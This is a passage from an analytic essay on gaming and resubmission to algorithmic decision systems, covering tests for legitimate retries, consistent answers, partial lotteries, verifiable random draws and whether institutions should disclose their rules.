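A ban on retries wouldn't remove the advantage either, because someone who can afford help can prepare one excellent submission, while someone without help may need a second attempt to supply a document she didn't know was required. But a right to unlimited reruns would favour people with spare time and let institutions blame everyone else for not using it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano similarly worry that advice that is too hard to follow can leave people blaming themselves. Automatic rechecking avoids this problem because nobody has to ask for it.

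### Five tests

An institution could allow another attempt only if the facts have changed or the person has provided new information. This test is easy to apply and excludes unchanged resubmissions. However, it would turn away someone whose complete file the system misread, since she has nothing to add. It would also let the borrower with the dummy accounts try again, because she really did open them.

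Another test is whether the person meets the purpose of the rule. This is closest to Cofone and Strandburg's definition, and it separates the misread applicant from the borrower with the dummy accounts. But the test is hard to apply, because institutions use proxies largely because they can't easily tell who meets the rule's purpose. People also disagree about purposes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish the features that do affect a decision from those that should. They mention a screening tool that favoured applicants named Jared, where the name affected the tool's decisions but should not have.

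A third test is whether success rests on evidence rather than noise. In practice, this means imagining the same submission run many times and asking what the average or majority result would be. A successful rerun agrees with the evidence if the applicant's true score is a passing 32 and bad luck caused the refusal, but not if her true score is a failing 28. The test can't detect errors that the system makes every time, such as the Bar-Ilan grader's deductions for the staff's own file.

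Honesty is a natural fourth test, but being honest is not the same as not gaming. The borrower can report her dummy accounts truthfully and still be gaming, while the defendant who lied about her addiction helped the court reach the decision it wanted. Her lie may still be wrong for other reasons. Institutions usually have good reason to require honesty, because if lying becomes common, they demand more documents from everybody, including people who struggle to get them. Allowing people to lie whenever they are sure the software is mistaken would also excuse many who are sure but wrong.

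The last test is what would happen if everyone did the same. Lenders would have safer customers if every borrower paid off debt, but would have to look for another proxy if they all opened dummy accounts. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe how people game systems for both altruistic and selfish reasons and designers respond with countermoves. Cofone and Strandburg cite a study of Uber in which drivers used online forums to share ways to game the app and the company kept closing the loopholes.

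The result of this test depends on how one describes the action. Decisions would become nearly meaningless if everyone resubmitted until accepted, but more accurate if everyone whose file the system misread resubmitted once. The second description is more favourable, but it is useful only if people can tell whether the system misread their file.

### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to a typical version of each case.

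| Case | New or changed facts? | Meets the rule's purpose? | Rests on evidence? | Honest? | Acceptable if everyone did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun after a plain error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-native speaker rewords a complaint | Only if the facts are now clearer | If the complaint is sound | If the facts decide it | Yes | Yes |
| Author polishes a paper for an AI reviewer | Only if the paper is now clearer | Depends on the research | Partly | Usually | No, if tuned to the score |
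| Broker probes for many clients | Not in the probes | Depends on the client | Depends on the advice | Only with real profiles | Depends on the advice |
| Auditor uses invented profiles | No | Seeks no outcome | Seeks no outcome | No | No |
| Advertiser resubmits a banned advertisement | Only if the content changes | Not if the ban was right | Not if the ban was right | Often not | No |

If the blood glucose meter in Suzuki's tests does meet the requirement, and the model refused it only because it quoted the wrong study, the refusal is a plain error. Only the new-facts test counts against sending the file again in that case, which suggests that the test is too strict as a general rule.

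An appeal would be better for everyone else, though, because the operator would learn of the mistake and could correct it in every affected case, as the staff at Bar-Ilan did. If people just rerun until the error goes away for them, it will keep affecting others. A rerun makes most sense when appeals are slow or unavailable.

The non-native speaker has a good case for resubmitting if her first letter obscured a relevant fact, such as the date she reported a missing payment, and her second makes it clear. If the facts were already clear and the system simply favors fluent English, rewording the letter resembles changing a name to avoid bias, because it removes a disadvantage unrelated to whether the bank owes her money.

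That defence covers making the letter clear, but not searching for a version that happens to win. In Priest's experiment with bank complaints, which did not vary native language, the particular wording mattered much more than the kind of person the writer sounded like. Someone who sends 36 versions and keeps the best answer is mostly collecting lucky wordings. Her complaint may be sound, but the one favourable answer doesn't show that. The same would be true of a native speaker.

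Polishing a paper is harder to judge because reviewers should take clear writing into account. Reorganising a confusing section helps human readers as well as the AI reviewer. But an author who generates 20 abstracts and submits the one with the highest AI score is selecting for whatever raises the score, which may include exaggeration. If everyone did this, the scores would be a worse guide to which papers were good, and authors would have to keep doing it to avoid falling behind. Tuning an abstract this way fits the definition of gaming even if every sentence is true, at least when it wins a place that the research doesn't merit. An author whose paper is excellent and who tunes the abstract because rivals do may only be protecting a deserved place, but still adds to the pressure on others to do the same.

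Whether a broker is gaming the system depends less on its probes than on the advice it gives afterward. Suppose it learns from many applications that the invented lender subtracts two points for every $1,000 of debt. It can tell one client to pay off $5,000 before applying, and another that a different lender would suit him better. Both kinds of advice help people use a rule they could not have worked out alone. But the broker could also help a third client game the system by telling him which debt to leave off the form.

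Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument for representatives supports a broker who acts for people who struggle to act for themselves. It gives less support to probing with invented customers, and none to hiding debts. A broker who serves only clients who can pay also widens the gap between those who have help and those who don't. That is a reason to fund free advice for everyone else rather than ban brokers, which would take help away from people who need it.

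The auditor looks worst on the new-facts and honesty tests because nothing in the profiles is true. For example, the auditor might send an employer two résumés that differ only in the name to see whether the system treats them differently. But the auditor doesn't want the job and so isn't seeking an unwarranted outcome, which means the audit isn't gaming under Cofone and Strandburg's definition. The deception lasts only as long as the test requires, and the results can help real applicants whom the system has misjudged.

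An audit can still do harm. A fictional candidate may take an interview slot from a real one, so the auditor should withdraw the application as soon as the decision arrives. If thousands of people ran their own audits, the invented applications could overwhelm the system, which is a reason to have recognised auditors and to share the results. A company trying to copy the decision rule could send the same profiles as an auditor, and the system's operator could not tell from the queries alone which of them had sent them.

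In the advertiser's case, resubmission puts the people who see the advertisement at risk. Suppose a platform bans an advertisement for a fake cancer cure, and the seller changes the background colour and tries again. With enough attempts, one version will probably get through and reach people who may give up real treatment. The argument from chance does not justify these attempts, because the seller has no right to publish a false advertisement, however unreliable the filter is.

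If the filter mistakes a charity's breast-screening advertisement for pornography, the advertisement still meets the purpose of the rule, and resubmitting it unchanged would be as honest as the meter maker's resubmission. If the platform refuses to look at any repeat, it penalises the charity for the seller's behaviour. A human check after the second refusal would help the charity and give the seller little. The seller can resubmit legitimately only by removing the false claim.

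### Why counting attempts settles little

The number of submissions doesn't distinguish legitimate probing from gaming. The author who tried 20 abstracts on a public model submits only once, and the seller of the fake cure may succeed on the second try. An honest claimant may submit four times because the agency asked for one missing document after another, and an auditor may send hundreds of profiles without seeking a favorable decision.

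A high number of attempts is more informative when the attempts are nearly identical. In the earlier example with independent errors, most people who first passed on the third attempt or later were unqualified, so a late success after nearly identical attempts deserves a closer look. That reasoning doesn't apply to the claimant who supplied a new document each time, because each submission gave the agency more evidence.

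Persistence might even count in someone's favour. Cofone and Strandburg quote Bambauer and Zarsky's suggestion that gaming could occasionally improve accuracy by letting ambitious or attentive people stand out when the system has underrated them. That is less plausible now that a language model can write the next version in seconds.

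## Consistent answers and deliberate randomness

An operator that can't tell honest repeats from gaming by counting attempts can instead give the same case the same answer every time, so that asking again gains nothing. It can also deliberately decide some cases at random, provided that each case gets only one draw.

### Keeping the answer the same

Each way of making answers consistent blocks some kinds of resubmission and leaves others open.

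| Method | Unchanged rerun | Rewording | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the answer, match on exact text | Stopped | Open | Open |
| Store the answer, match on facts | Stopped | Mostly stopped | Open |
| Deterministic inference | Stopped until the model or hardware changes | Open | Open |
| Majority of five runs | Less useful | Slightly less useful | Open |
| A person decides borderline cases | Stopped if the person's decision stands | Depends on the person | Open |

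A system that stores its decisions has to recognise repeat submissions. It usually does this with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Looking up a hash is fast, but changing a single character produces a completely different one, so an applicant can defeat the check by adding a comma.

Treating similar texts as repeats causes a different problem. Two loan forms may differ in only one digit, yet a borrower with a debt of $10,000 passes and one with a debt of $15,000 fails. A complaint can also be completely reworded without adding a new fact. The system should therefore store each decision under the person, the purpose and the facts. This is easy for the invented lender, which uses only two numbers. For a letter, a model must first extract the facts, and what it extracts may vary with the wording. Priest's standardised complaints had the same weakness because they kept traces of the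 original vocabulary.

Deterministic inference, which makes identical inputs produce identical outputs, needs no record of earlier attempts. It also treats two people with identical files alike, which keeping a separate record for each person doesn't guarantee. But it doesn't prevent people from rewording their submissions, and may even help them search for a version that succeeds. An author testing 20 versions of an abstract on an AI reviewer needs several reviews of each if the scores vary by chance, but only one of each if the same text always gets the same score.

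Majority voting makes each submission's result less random but doesn't stop people from resubmitting. The applicant on 28 passes a majority of five runs 16% of the time. If she submits five times and the system votes afresh each time, she has a 59% chance of at least one acceptance, compared with 83% without voting. To prevent this, the operator also has to store the majority result.

Sending borderline cases to a person works only if the operator can find them. Xie and Alanwar's models often changed verdicts they had given with high confidence, so a model's stated confidence is a poor guide. Disagreement between several models or runs is more direct evidence, but it can create a lot of work. In Singh and Castillo's study of Catalan prisons, all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the inmates, so sending every disagreement to a person would have meant reviewing more than 500 of the 1,881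 cases. People are inconsistent too. Jain and colleagues point out that trained judges disagree with each other about the same case, and with their own past decisions on similar ones. Applicants will therefore resubmit in the hope of reaching a different officer unless the agency lets the first officer's decision stand.

Stored answers also outlast the model that produced them. After an update, two people with the same facts can get different answers because one applied a month earlier. Setting an expiry date on stored answers limits this, but reassessing everyone with the new model can hurt people who made changes to meet the old one's criteria. Singh and Castillo warn that an inmate's progress may not show up in the next assessment if the new model gives less weight to the things that improved. The operator could record which model made each decision, and assess a returning applicant with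 both that model and the current one.

### Appeals need a fresh decision

The main objection to storing answers is that it can make an error permanent. If a model refuses the blood glucose meter because it quotes the wrong study, the system will repeat the stored refusal however often the maker asks. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, storing answers would keep out all 50 qualified people whom the system wrongly refused on the first attempt. An operator that stores decisions therefore owes people an appeal that decides the case again without relying on the stored answer.

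A fresh decision of the same quality isn't enough, though. Suppose that all 500 refused applicants appeal, of whom 50 are qualified.

| How the operator decides appeals | Qualified people let in | Unqualified people let in |
|---|---|---|
| One more run, independent errors | 45 | 45 |
| Majority of five runs, independent errors | 50 | 4 |
| Majority of five runs, errors only in toss-up cases | 25 | 25 |

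The last row assumes, as before, that most answers are stable and a minority could change between runs. Running the same system again can't settle the unstable cases, so the appeal has to add something the first decision lacked, such as a missing document or a person who reads the original file.

The new decision also has to replace the old one wherever the old one has been shared. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases where Catalan prison staff lowered an inmate's high risk score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then quoted the software's original score to oppose release. But a store of past decisions makes it easier to correct an error for everyone, because the operator can search it for other decisions that relied on the same misread passage.

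### When a random rule beats a fixed one

Consistency has a drawback when people change their facts to fit a known rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, by Braverman and Garg, gives a small example in which chance helps. Half the population is qualified and has high grades, and the other half is unqualified and has low grades. Anyone with a low grade can fake a high one for half of what acceptance is worth to them. Every fixed rule gets half the decisions wrong, because even a rule that accepts only high grades leads everyone with a low grade to fake a high one.

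Now suppose the institution accepts everyone with a high grade and a random half of those with low grades. Faking raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, but that benefit exactly equals the cost of faking, so nobody gains by it. The institution decides correctly about all the qualified people and half the unqualified ones, or 75% of the population.

Fixed rules fail there because no grade exists that only qualified people can reach. The lender in the earlier example of strategic behaviour had such a grade, a score of 650, but some qualified people had to pay for a trick to reach it. Braverman and Garg include that spending by defining a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features.

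Suppose 400 applicants have scores spread evenly from 400 to 800, and those at 600 or above are qualified. As before, acceptance is worth 5 and the trick costs 1 for every 10 points. The lender loses 5 for each wrong decision.

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Spent by qualified people | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 600 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| Threshold of 650 | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| Chance rises evenly from 0% at 575 to 100% at 625 | 12.5 on average | 0 | 62.5 |

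Under the random rule, ten extra points cost 1 and raise the chance of acceptance by at most 20 percentage points, a gain worth at most 1. The trick therefore never leaves anyone better off, and it would always lose money if the chance rose slightly more gradually. Braverman and Garg prove more generally that, for a single feature and under reasonable assumptions about costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change that feature.

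The promise is hard to keep. Once nobody uses the trick, the scores are accurate, and the lender can see that a plain threshold of 600 would now make no mistakes. Switching to it would avoid 12.5 wrong decisions this year, but next year's applicants would expect the threshold and start using the trick again. According to the same paper, any random rule that is more accurate than every fixed one creates this temptation, so the institution needs some way to commit itself to the random rule.

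The temptation to abandon randomness grows when many institutions choose from the same applicants. One college's admission rule has little effect on whether students learn to game applications, so the college is harmed by its own random mistakes while most of the benefit of discouraging gaming goes to others. Applicants also get more chances at a lucky result, because applying once to each of five independent lenders is like applying to one lender five times.

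Braverman and Garg suggest giving institutions less precise information instead of asking them to ignore some of what they know. If a credit bureau gave lenders only a score with random noise added, each lender could apply a fixed threshold and applicants would still be unsure of the result. In some of their examples, this makes decisions more accurate than precise information would. It can also even out error rates between two equally qualified groups when gaming is harder for one than the other.

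Their results cover only one feature. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) gives conditions that apply to rules of any kind. A random choice between rules beats the best fixed rule if that rule still makes mistakes after people respond to it, and if at least two equally good rules exist that people can't game in the same way. The best random choice is never worse than the best fixed rule, because the institution can always put all the probability on a single rule.

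Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models, one based on the number of credit accounts and the other on years at the same address. Faking either feature costs 3, and acceptance is worth 5. If applicants know which model the lender uses, the unqualified ones pay 3 to gain 5. If the lender tosses a coin to choose the model for each applicant, faking one feature costs 3 for an average gain of 2.5, and faking both costs 6 for a gain of 5, so neither is worthwhile. Geary and Gouk think such pairs of models are realistic because features often overlap, so different models can rely on different features. Their work is mathematical, and they didn't test it on real applicants.

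### One draw per case

In Geary and Gouk's design, the system picks a new rule for every prediction. This deters faking if everyone applies once, but not if resubmission is free. An applicant who fakes one feature and can apply twice has a 75% chance of being judged at least once by the rule she prepared for. Her expected benefit is 3.75, more than the 3 she gave up to fake the feature.

The lender's rising chance fails in the same way. An applicant on 590 has a 30% chance with one try and an 83% chance with five. Gaming also becomes worthwhile again for people who had given up on it. Someone on 570 can spend 1.5 to reach 585, where one try succeeds 20% of the time and is worth 1. Five tries succeed 67% of the time and are worth about 3.4. If tries are unlimited, everyone above 575 gets in eventually, and reaching that level is worthwhile for anyone above 525. The lender would then accept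 75 unqualified people, compared with 50 under a plain threshold of 600, so it would have done better without the randomness.

The remedy is to draw a random number once for each case and keep it, so that applicants gain nothing by resubmitting the same form but can still be accepted if their circumstances improve. Suppose the lender draws a number from 1 to 100 and accepts the applicant if it is no higher than her percentage chance. An applicant with a score of 590 who draws 62 is refused, and resending the form doesn't change her number. If she pays off debt and her score rises to 610, her chance becomes 70% and she is accepted with the same 62.

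It doesn't stop all gaming after a refusal. Before she applies, the applicant on 590 could pay 3.5 for the trick and raise her chance from 30% to 100%, a gain worth exactly 3.5. Once the lender has refused her, her chance without the trick is zero, so paying 3.5 gets her certain acceptance, worth 5. The lender therefore also has to let decisions stand for a set period, or check that a change is real before it reconsiders. It should make a new draw for each period, because otherwise someone who once drew 98 would be at a disadvantage for years.

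Engineers who collect private data faced this problem earlier. Survey researchers have long used coin tosses to protect people who answer sensitive questions. In one version, each person tells the truth three times out of four on average, so a single "yes" is weak evidence. But if the researcher asks the same person 100 times, with new coin tosses each time, and hears "yes" 75 times, the true answer is almost certainly yes. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google used to gather statistics from its Chrome browser. The user's computer adds noise to the true answer once, stores the result and bases every later report on it. It also adds new noise to each report, which makes it harder to track the user by the stored answer. Someone who averages thousands of reports can therefore recover only the stored answer, which may differ from the true one.

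Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge that the protection holds fully only if the true value stays the same or changes in an unrelated way. A person who reports her age in days has a new value every morning and so gets a new noisy answer, and together the answers reveal her age. A lender that stored a separate draw for every exact income would have the same problem, since an applicant could get new draws by reporting $50,000, $50,001 and $50,002. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, found a similar weakness in a commercial database that attached fixed noise to each question, because people could ask almost the same question in another form. A system should therefore make one draw for each person and purpose, and keep it when the wording or figures change.

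In the US lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, officials used to draw from all registrations, so someone registered by several employers had several chances. For fiscal year 2025, they began drawing people instead of registrations.

| Fiscal year | Unit drawn | Eligible registrations | Registrations for people entered more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Registration | 758,994 | 408,891 |
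| 2025 | Person | 470,342 | 47,314 |
| 2026 | Person | 343,981 | 7,828 |

The figures on repeated entries come from Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm. USCIS (2024), the agency that runs the lottery, reported about 446,000 people in the 2024 round and 442,000 in the next, so the first drop came almost entirely from fewer entries per person. The new draw may not be the only cause, because USCIS also investigated fraud, and the rule behind the change, DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), dealt with false registrations too. The rule also covered passports and other identifying information, because one draw per person works only if the agency can identify each person.

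In February 2026, a weighted draw favouring higher-paid applicants replaced the H-1B draw that gave everyone equal odds, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). Under the new draw, according to USCIS's *H-1B Registration Tool*, people at the lowest wage level get one entry in the pool and others get more, but the draw still selects people rather than registrations, so extra registrations from other employers don't add entries.

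### Lotteries among near-equal candidates

Jain and colleagues want institutions to use lotteries for fairness, even where nobody is gaming the system. They argue that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker than a rival's should have some chance. They add that the ranking of claims is uncertain. In one US census dataset, 95% of people have recorded features found among both high and low earners, so no model using only those features could reliably tell the two groups apart.

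In their main design, the institution gives half the places to the highest scorers and fills only the other half by lottery, drawing from the candidates nearest the cut-off. If 1,000 people compete for 250 places, the top 125 get in directly. The next 250 enter a draw for the remaining 125 places, with better odds for higher scores.

Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest scores found such people 63.3% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. The partial lottery reduced this by only 0.8%, or at most about two people in 250. The reduction is small because the model predicts poorly near the cut-off, where the lottery replaces it.

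Another option is to use a lottery where several models disagree. The institution trains 11 models on different halves of the data and accepts everyone whom all 11 place in the top quarter. It fills the remaining places by lottery, with each applicant's odds based on how many models chose them. With one type of model, this assigned about a third of the places by lot and reduced the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when the same number of places were assigned by lot around the cut-off.

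The case for lotteries is stronger when many institutions use similar systems and so refuse the same people. According to Jain and colleagues, over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies buy hiring tools from the same vendor. If three companies each gave a candidate just below the cutoff an independent 30% chance of an interview, she would have a 66% chance of getting at least one. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two decision-makers, a lottery reduced expected success by 2%, but over 20% fewer people were rejected by every decision-maker.

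This benefit depends on each institution making its own random draw, but separate draws also weakened the deterrent in Braverman and Garg's model. The two arguments conflict wherever candidates can use tricks to improve their scores. Separate draws make most sense when the features are hard to fake, or when exclusion from a whole field would do more harm than some extra gaming.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that weighted lotteries can be grossly unfair. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and another a 1% chance, a lottery weighted by those figures will sometimes give the kidney to the second. Jain and colleagues accept this objection, so their design leaves very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. But any partial lottery still has cutoffs. In the example with 250 places, the candidate ranked 375th has a fair chance and the one ranked 376th has none,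 so people near that cutoff still have a reason to raise their scores.

Institutions may object to giving up accuracy, but Jain and colleagues reply that the loss may not be real when the scores are less precise than they look. Applicants may object too. Singh and Castillo note, citing a study of public attitudes, that people affected by such decisions often dislike randomisation. In Singh and Castillo's tests, the lowest-score rule balanced the two kinds of error better than choosing a model at random or combining the models.

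Lotteries are also wrong for some decisions. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court has to judge each defendant's case without comparing it with others. The same reasoning seems to exclude benefits that the law grants to everyone who qualifies, because eligible families aren't competing for places.

### Making the draw random and checkable

An institution that uses a language model to read applications may also want it to draw the lots. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested this by telling four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random regardless of content. Each request carried an identifier, a long code that is normally random.

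OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sent nine of 1,008 requests to review, close to the right rate, but its choices followed the requests' codes. It selected five of the six requests whose codes fell in the lowest 1% of possible values. In a second test with new requests, it selected 17 of the 18 with such codes and none of the other 990. The other three models selected four, two and none of the first 1,008 requests. When Ezaki and colleagues forbade the use of the identifier or any other field, no model selected any requests.

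All four models did much better when the request included a random number, even without instructions to use it. They followed the number in 383 of 384 answers. In a larger test with 1,008 requests, only six had a number that meant they should be reviewed, and every model selected all six for review. Six cases are too few to show that the models would be reliable in practice, and all the requests were artificial.

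Because the answers depend on identifiers, an unchanged resubmission gets a new draw if it is given a new identifier, while decisions that share an identifier may not be independent. In a separate task, four copies of GPT-6 Sol each had to decide whether to take part, with a target of one in three. Groups that saw the same identifier were unanimous 91% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance. Lenders that use the same model and share an application number could therefore all refuse the same person. A sender who can choose the identifier might also be able to use it to get the result they want.

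Ezaki and colleagues advise generating the random numbers in trusted code, so that senders can't predict or influence them. For decisions that should stay the same, they suggest the code could generate the number by combining an identifier with a secret value, though they didn't test this. A lender could use this method to limit each case to one draw, with the applicant's verified identity as the identifier.

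Trusted code protects the institution from applicants, but the institution could still secretly repeat the draw until its preferred applicant won. The standard remedy in cryptography is to settle everything else about the draw before the random number exists.

1. The agency publishes its method and names a future public number that it doesn't control, such as a national lottery result on a given evening.
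2. When applications close, it fixes the list of candidates and their chances, adds a long secret code and publishes a hash of the whole. The hash doesn't reveal the list, but it would no longer match if the agency changed an entry.
3. After the lottery result appears, a published program turns it into a number from 1 to 100.
4. An auditor receives the list and the secret code, checks them against the hash and repeats the calculation.

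In the earlier example with one entry each, Ann would win if the result were 1 to 45, Ben if it were 46 to 75 and Cara if it were 76 to 100. If the result is 62, Ben gets the place, and the agency could not have arranged that result.

A lender that makes decisions every day can't wait for a public lottery each time. It could publish the hash of a secret key in January, compute each applicant's number from the key and her identity, and reveal the key in December. Applicants could then recompute their numbers, and the lender would start the next year with a new key. To prevent the lender from picking a key that favors its friends, the calculation should also include a public number drawn after the hash is published.

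These checks cover the draw itself, but not how the agency set the odds. If the agency underestimated Cara's claim, an honest draw would still give her too small a chance, and she would need to appeal the score.

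## What a system should reveal

An agency that lets the public check its lottery still has to decide how much to tell people about the scores that set their odds. Lenders, employers and journals must also decide how much to tell the applicants they refuse. Applicants can use this information to correct a mistake or improve their position, but also to game the system.

### What an institution can disclose

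| What the applicant learns | What she can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Appeal, reapply or go elsewhere | With enough tries, she can find the threshold |
| The reasons | Correct errors and see which facts matter | She learns which facts to hide |
| Her score | See whether a change helped | A few scores can reveal the weights |
| Her distance from the threshold | Judge whether another try is realistic | She learns how far to push a feature she can fake |
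| Advice | Make the change that would reverse the decision | One piece of advice can reveal the whole boundary |
| The full rule | Check the decision and plan ahead | Everyone who wants to fake a feature learns it too |
| The system's flip rate | Judge whether she was unlucky | She may rerun her application until it passes |

The institution can also reveal different things to different people. It might publish how often the system is wrong, show the whole rule only to an auditor, and tell each applicant about her own case.

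### The argument for secrecy

Institutions often defend secrecy by saying that people would exploit anything they learned. According to Cofone and Strandburg, New York City's school officials give this as one reason for not telling parents how the admissions lottery works. The argument has four premises:

1. People would use the information to change what they submit.
2. The changes would win them outcomes they don't merit.
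3. Secrecy would prevent the changes.
4. The harm prevented would exceed the good that disclosure would do.

People respond to what they know about a rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two examples from research on poverty. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility, and the manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

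But people rarely respond as precisely as the theory of strategic classification assumes. If everyone knew a cut-off and how to reach it, scores would pile up at the cut-off and leave a gap just below. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that US credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern, although lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their better loans. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did pile up at the pass mark, but teachers rather than students caused this, by adjusting marks to get students over it. The pattern disappeared after marking reforms in 2012.

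Even people who know the exact rule can misjudge it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants were told how much each feature counted and given a limited budget for improving their features. They tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, especially when there were many features or very unequal weights. An applicant to the invented lender who makes this mistake might earn $5,000 more instead of paying off $5,000 of debt, and reach 25 points instead of the 30 she needs. Such mistakes can also hurt the institution. In the paper's model, qualified people can stop short of the threshold while unqualified ones go past it, so the institution would sometimes do better if applicants understood its rule.

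Whether people gain an undeserved result by changing what they do depends largely on how good the proxy is. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone without that devotion would do so much unpaid work to get the job. A single ten-hour stint would be easy to fake, but it would be a poor proxy even if the rule were secret, because people volunteer briefly for many reasons. Accurate rules are therefore usually hard to game. The exceptions are rules based on a sign that people can easily change without changing what it indicates. Police might identify gang members by watching who enters a hideout, but this stops working once the gang finds out and moves.

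Cofone and Strandburg also see little reason to hide a very inaccurate rule. They argue that it wrongly refuses so many people that an applicant's strategic change may as easily correct an error as create one. This is less convincing when most applicants are unqualified. Suppose a rule is wrong 40% of the time, and 100 qualified and 900 unqualified people apply. It refuses 40 qualified people and 540 unqualified ones, so if everyone it refused learned how to pass, the unqualified people who newly passed would outnumber the qualified ones by more than 13 to one. But the rule already accepts six unqualified people for every qualified one, which is a reason to replace it rather than keep it secret.

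Secrecy is easiest to defend for rules of middling accuracy. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule people could game if they knew it is sometimes the best available, because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build. But an institution's pattern of errors can cast doubt on its stated concern about gaming. For example, a lender that already accepts many bad borrowers and refuses few good ones doesn't seem very worried about wrongly accepting people.

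### When people have to guess the rule

The argument also assumes that people who don't know a rule can't act on it. Computer security has long dealt with a similar assumption, called security by obscurity. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can help a little, because an attacker first has to work out how it operates. Relying on secrecy is dangerous because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps out the people who might have reported it. Security engineers instead follow the principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military codes in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design.

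The comparison is imperfect because the users of a code can replace a leaked key, but a lender can't make a feature hard to fake by changing a number. The warning about leaks still applies, though. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* mentions a project in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret Schufa credit score.

The same study examines the effect of slightly wrong guesses about a hidden rule. It defines the price of opacity as the decision-maker's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. In the earlier example, 400 applicants have scores spread evenly from 400 to 800, those with 600 or more are qualified, and the lender sets its threshold at 650 to allow for a 50-point trick. The lender makes no mistakes if applicants know the threshold. The table shows the results if they have to guess it.

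| Threshold applicants believe in | Qualified people the lender refuses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 650 (correct) | None | 0 |
| 640 | Those who start from 600 to 649 | 50 |
| 660 | Those who start from 600 to 609 | 10 |

If they guess 640, those below it who find the trick worth using raise their scores only to 640, and those already between 640 and 649 do nothing, thinking they are safe. Judged by original scores, the guess misclassifies only ten people, but it leads to 50 wrong refusals. If they guess 660, people below 610 decide that the trick isn't worth using, and some others use it more than they need to.

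*Strategic Classification in the Dark* also shows that secrecy must make decisions worse if the number of people whose results change because they guessed the rule wrongly is more than twice the number of mistakes the open rule would make. All of these people would have passed if they had known the rule. Refusing the unqualified ones corrects mistakes the open rule would have made, while refusing the qualified ones creates new mistakes. The corrections can't outnumber the open rule's mistakes, so they make up less than half of a group this large, and the rest are new mistakes. When the group is smaller, secrecy can help or hurt.

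The researchers then simulated guessing with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a US lending platform. When each applicant learned from only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. When each learned from 4,096 results, secrecy still raised the error rate by about four points. The researchers used the platform's own risk scores to decide who was creditworthy and did not check repayment.

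*Strategic Classification in the Dark* compares an open rule with a secret one designed as if everybody knew it. In its test with a simulated lender, about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under the open rule failed under the secret one when information was scarce. People with few connections on the platform did worst. One applicant would have got a loan with her real figures, but most of the people she could learn from had been refused, so she changed her figures and the lender refused her as a result. A lender that knew its applicants' beliefs could adjust its rule. If it knew that everyone in the example guessed 640, it could lower the threshold to 640 and make ten mistakes instead of 50. But secrecy makes it harder for the lender to predict what applicants will do.

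People can also infer a rule from earlier ones, for example when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model a decision-maker that can revise its rule after each case. If it hides the current rule, applicants respond to an average of past rules, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the next one. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by

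1 ÷ (1 − γ), or by k,

depending on the circumstances, where k is the largest number of different profiles that people can make look the same. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

The first factor arises because people keep responding to rules that the decision-maker has already dropped. The second arises because the decision-maker loses information when applicants have to guess. In the standard model, applicants who know the rule and can't meet it leave their figures alone, so the decision-maker can learn from their real profiles. Applicants who are guessing may change their figures anyway, and if 20 kinds of applicant can end up with the same file, the decision-maker can't tell which kind it has misjudged. These are worst cases, and the model assumes that some rule would make no mistakes. Under these assumptions secrecy can backfire badly, but the result doesn't show how often it does.

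### What openness costs, and who pays

Björkegren and colleagues measured the downside of openness in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as many digital lenders do, and offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the way the app made its guesses.

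Openness reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by an average of 23%. The researchers also built rules that gave less weight to habits people could easily change. They had identified these habits by paying participants to change particular ones, and found that outgoing calls and texts were easier to alter than incoming ones. Openness reduced the performance of these rules by only about 8%, so most of the loss seen with standard rules came from using rules that weren't designed for openness.

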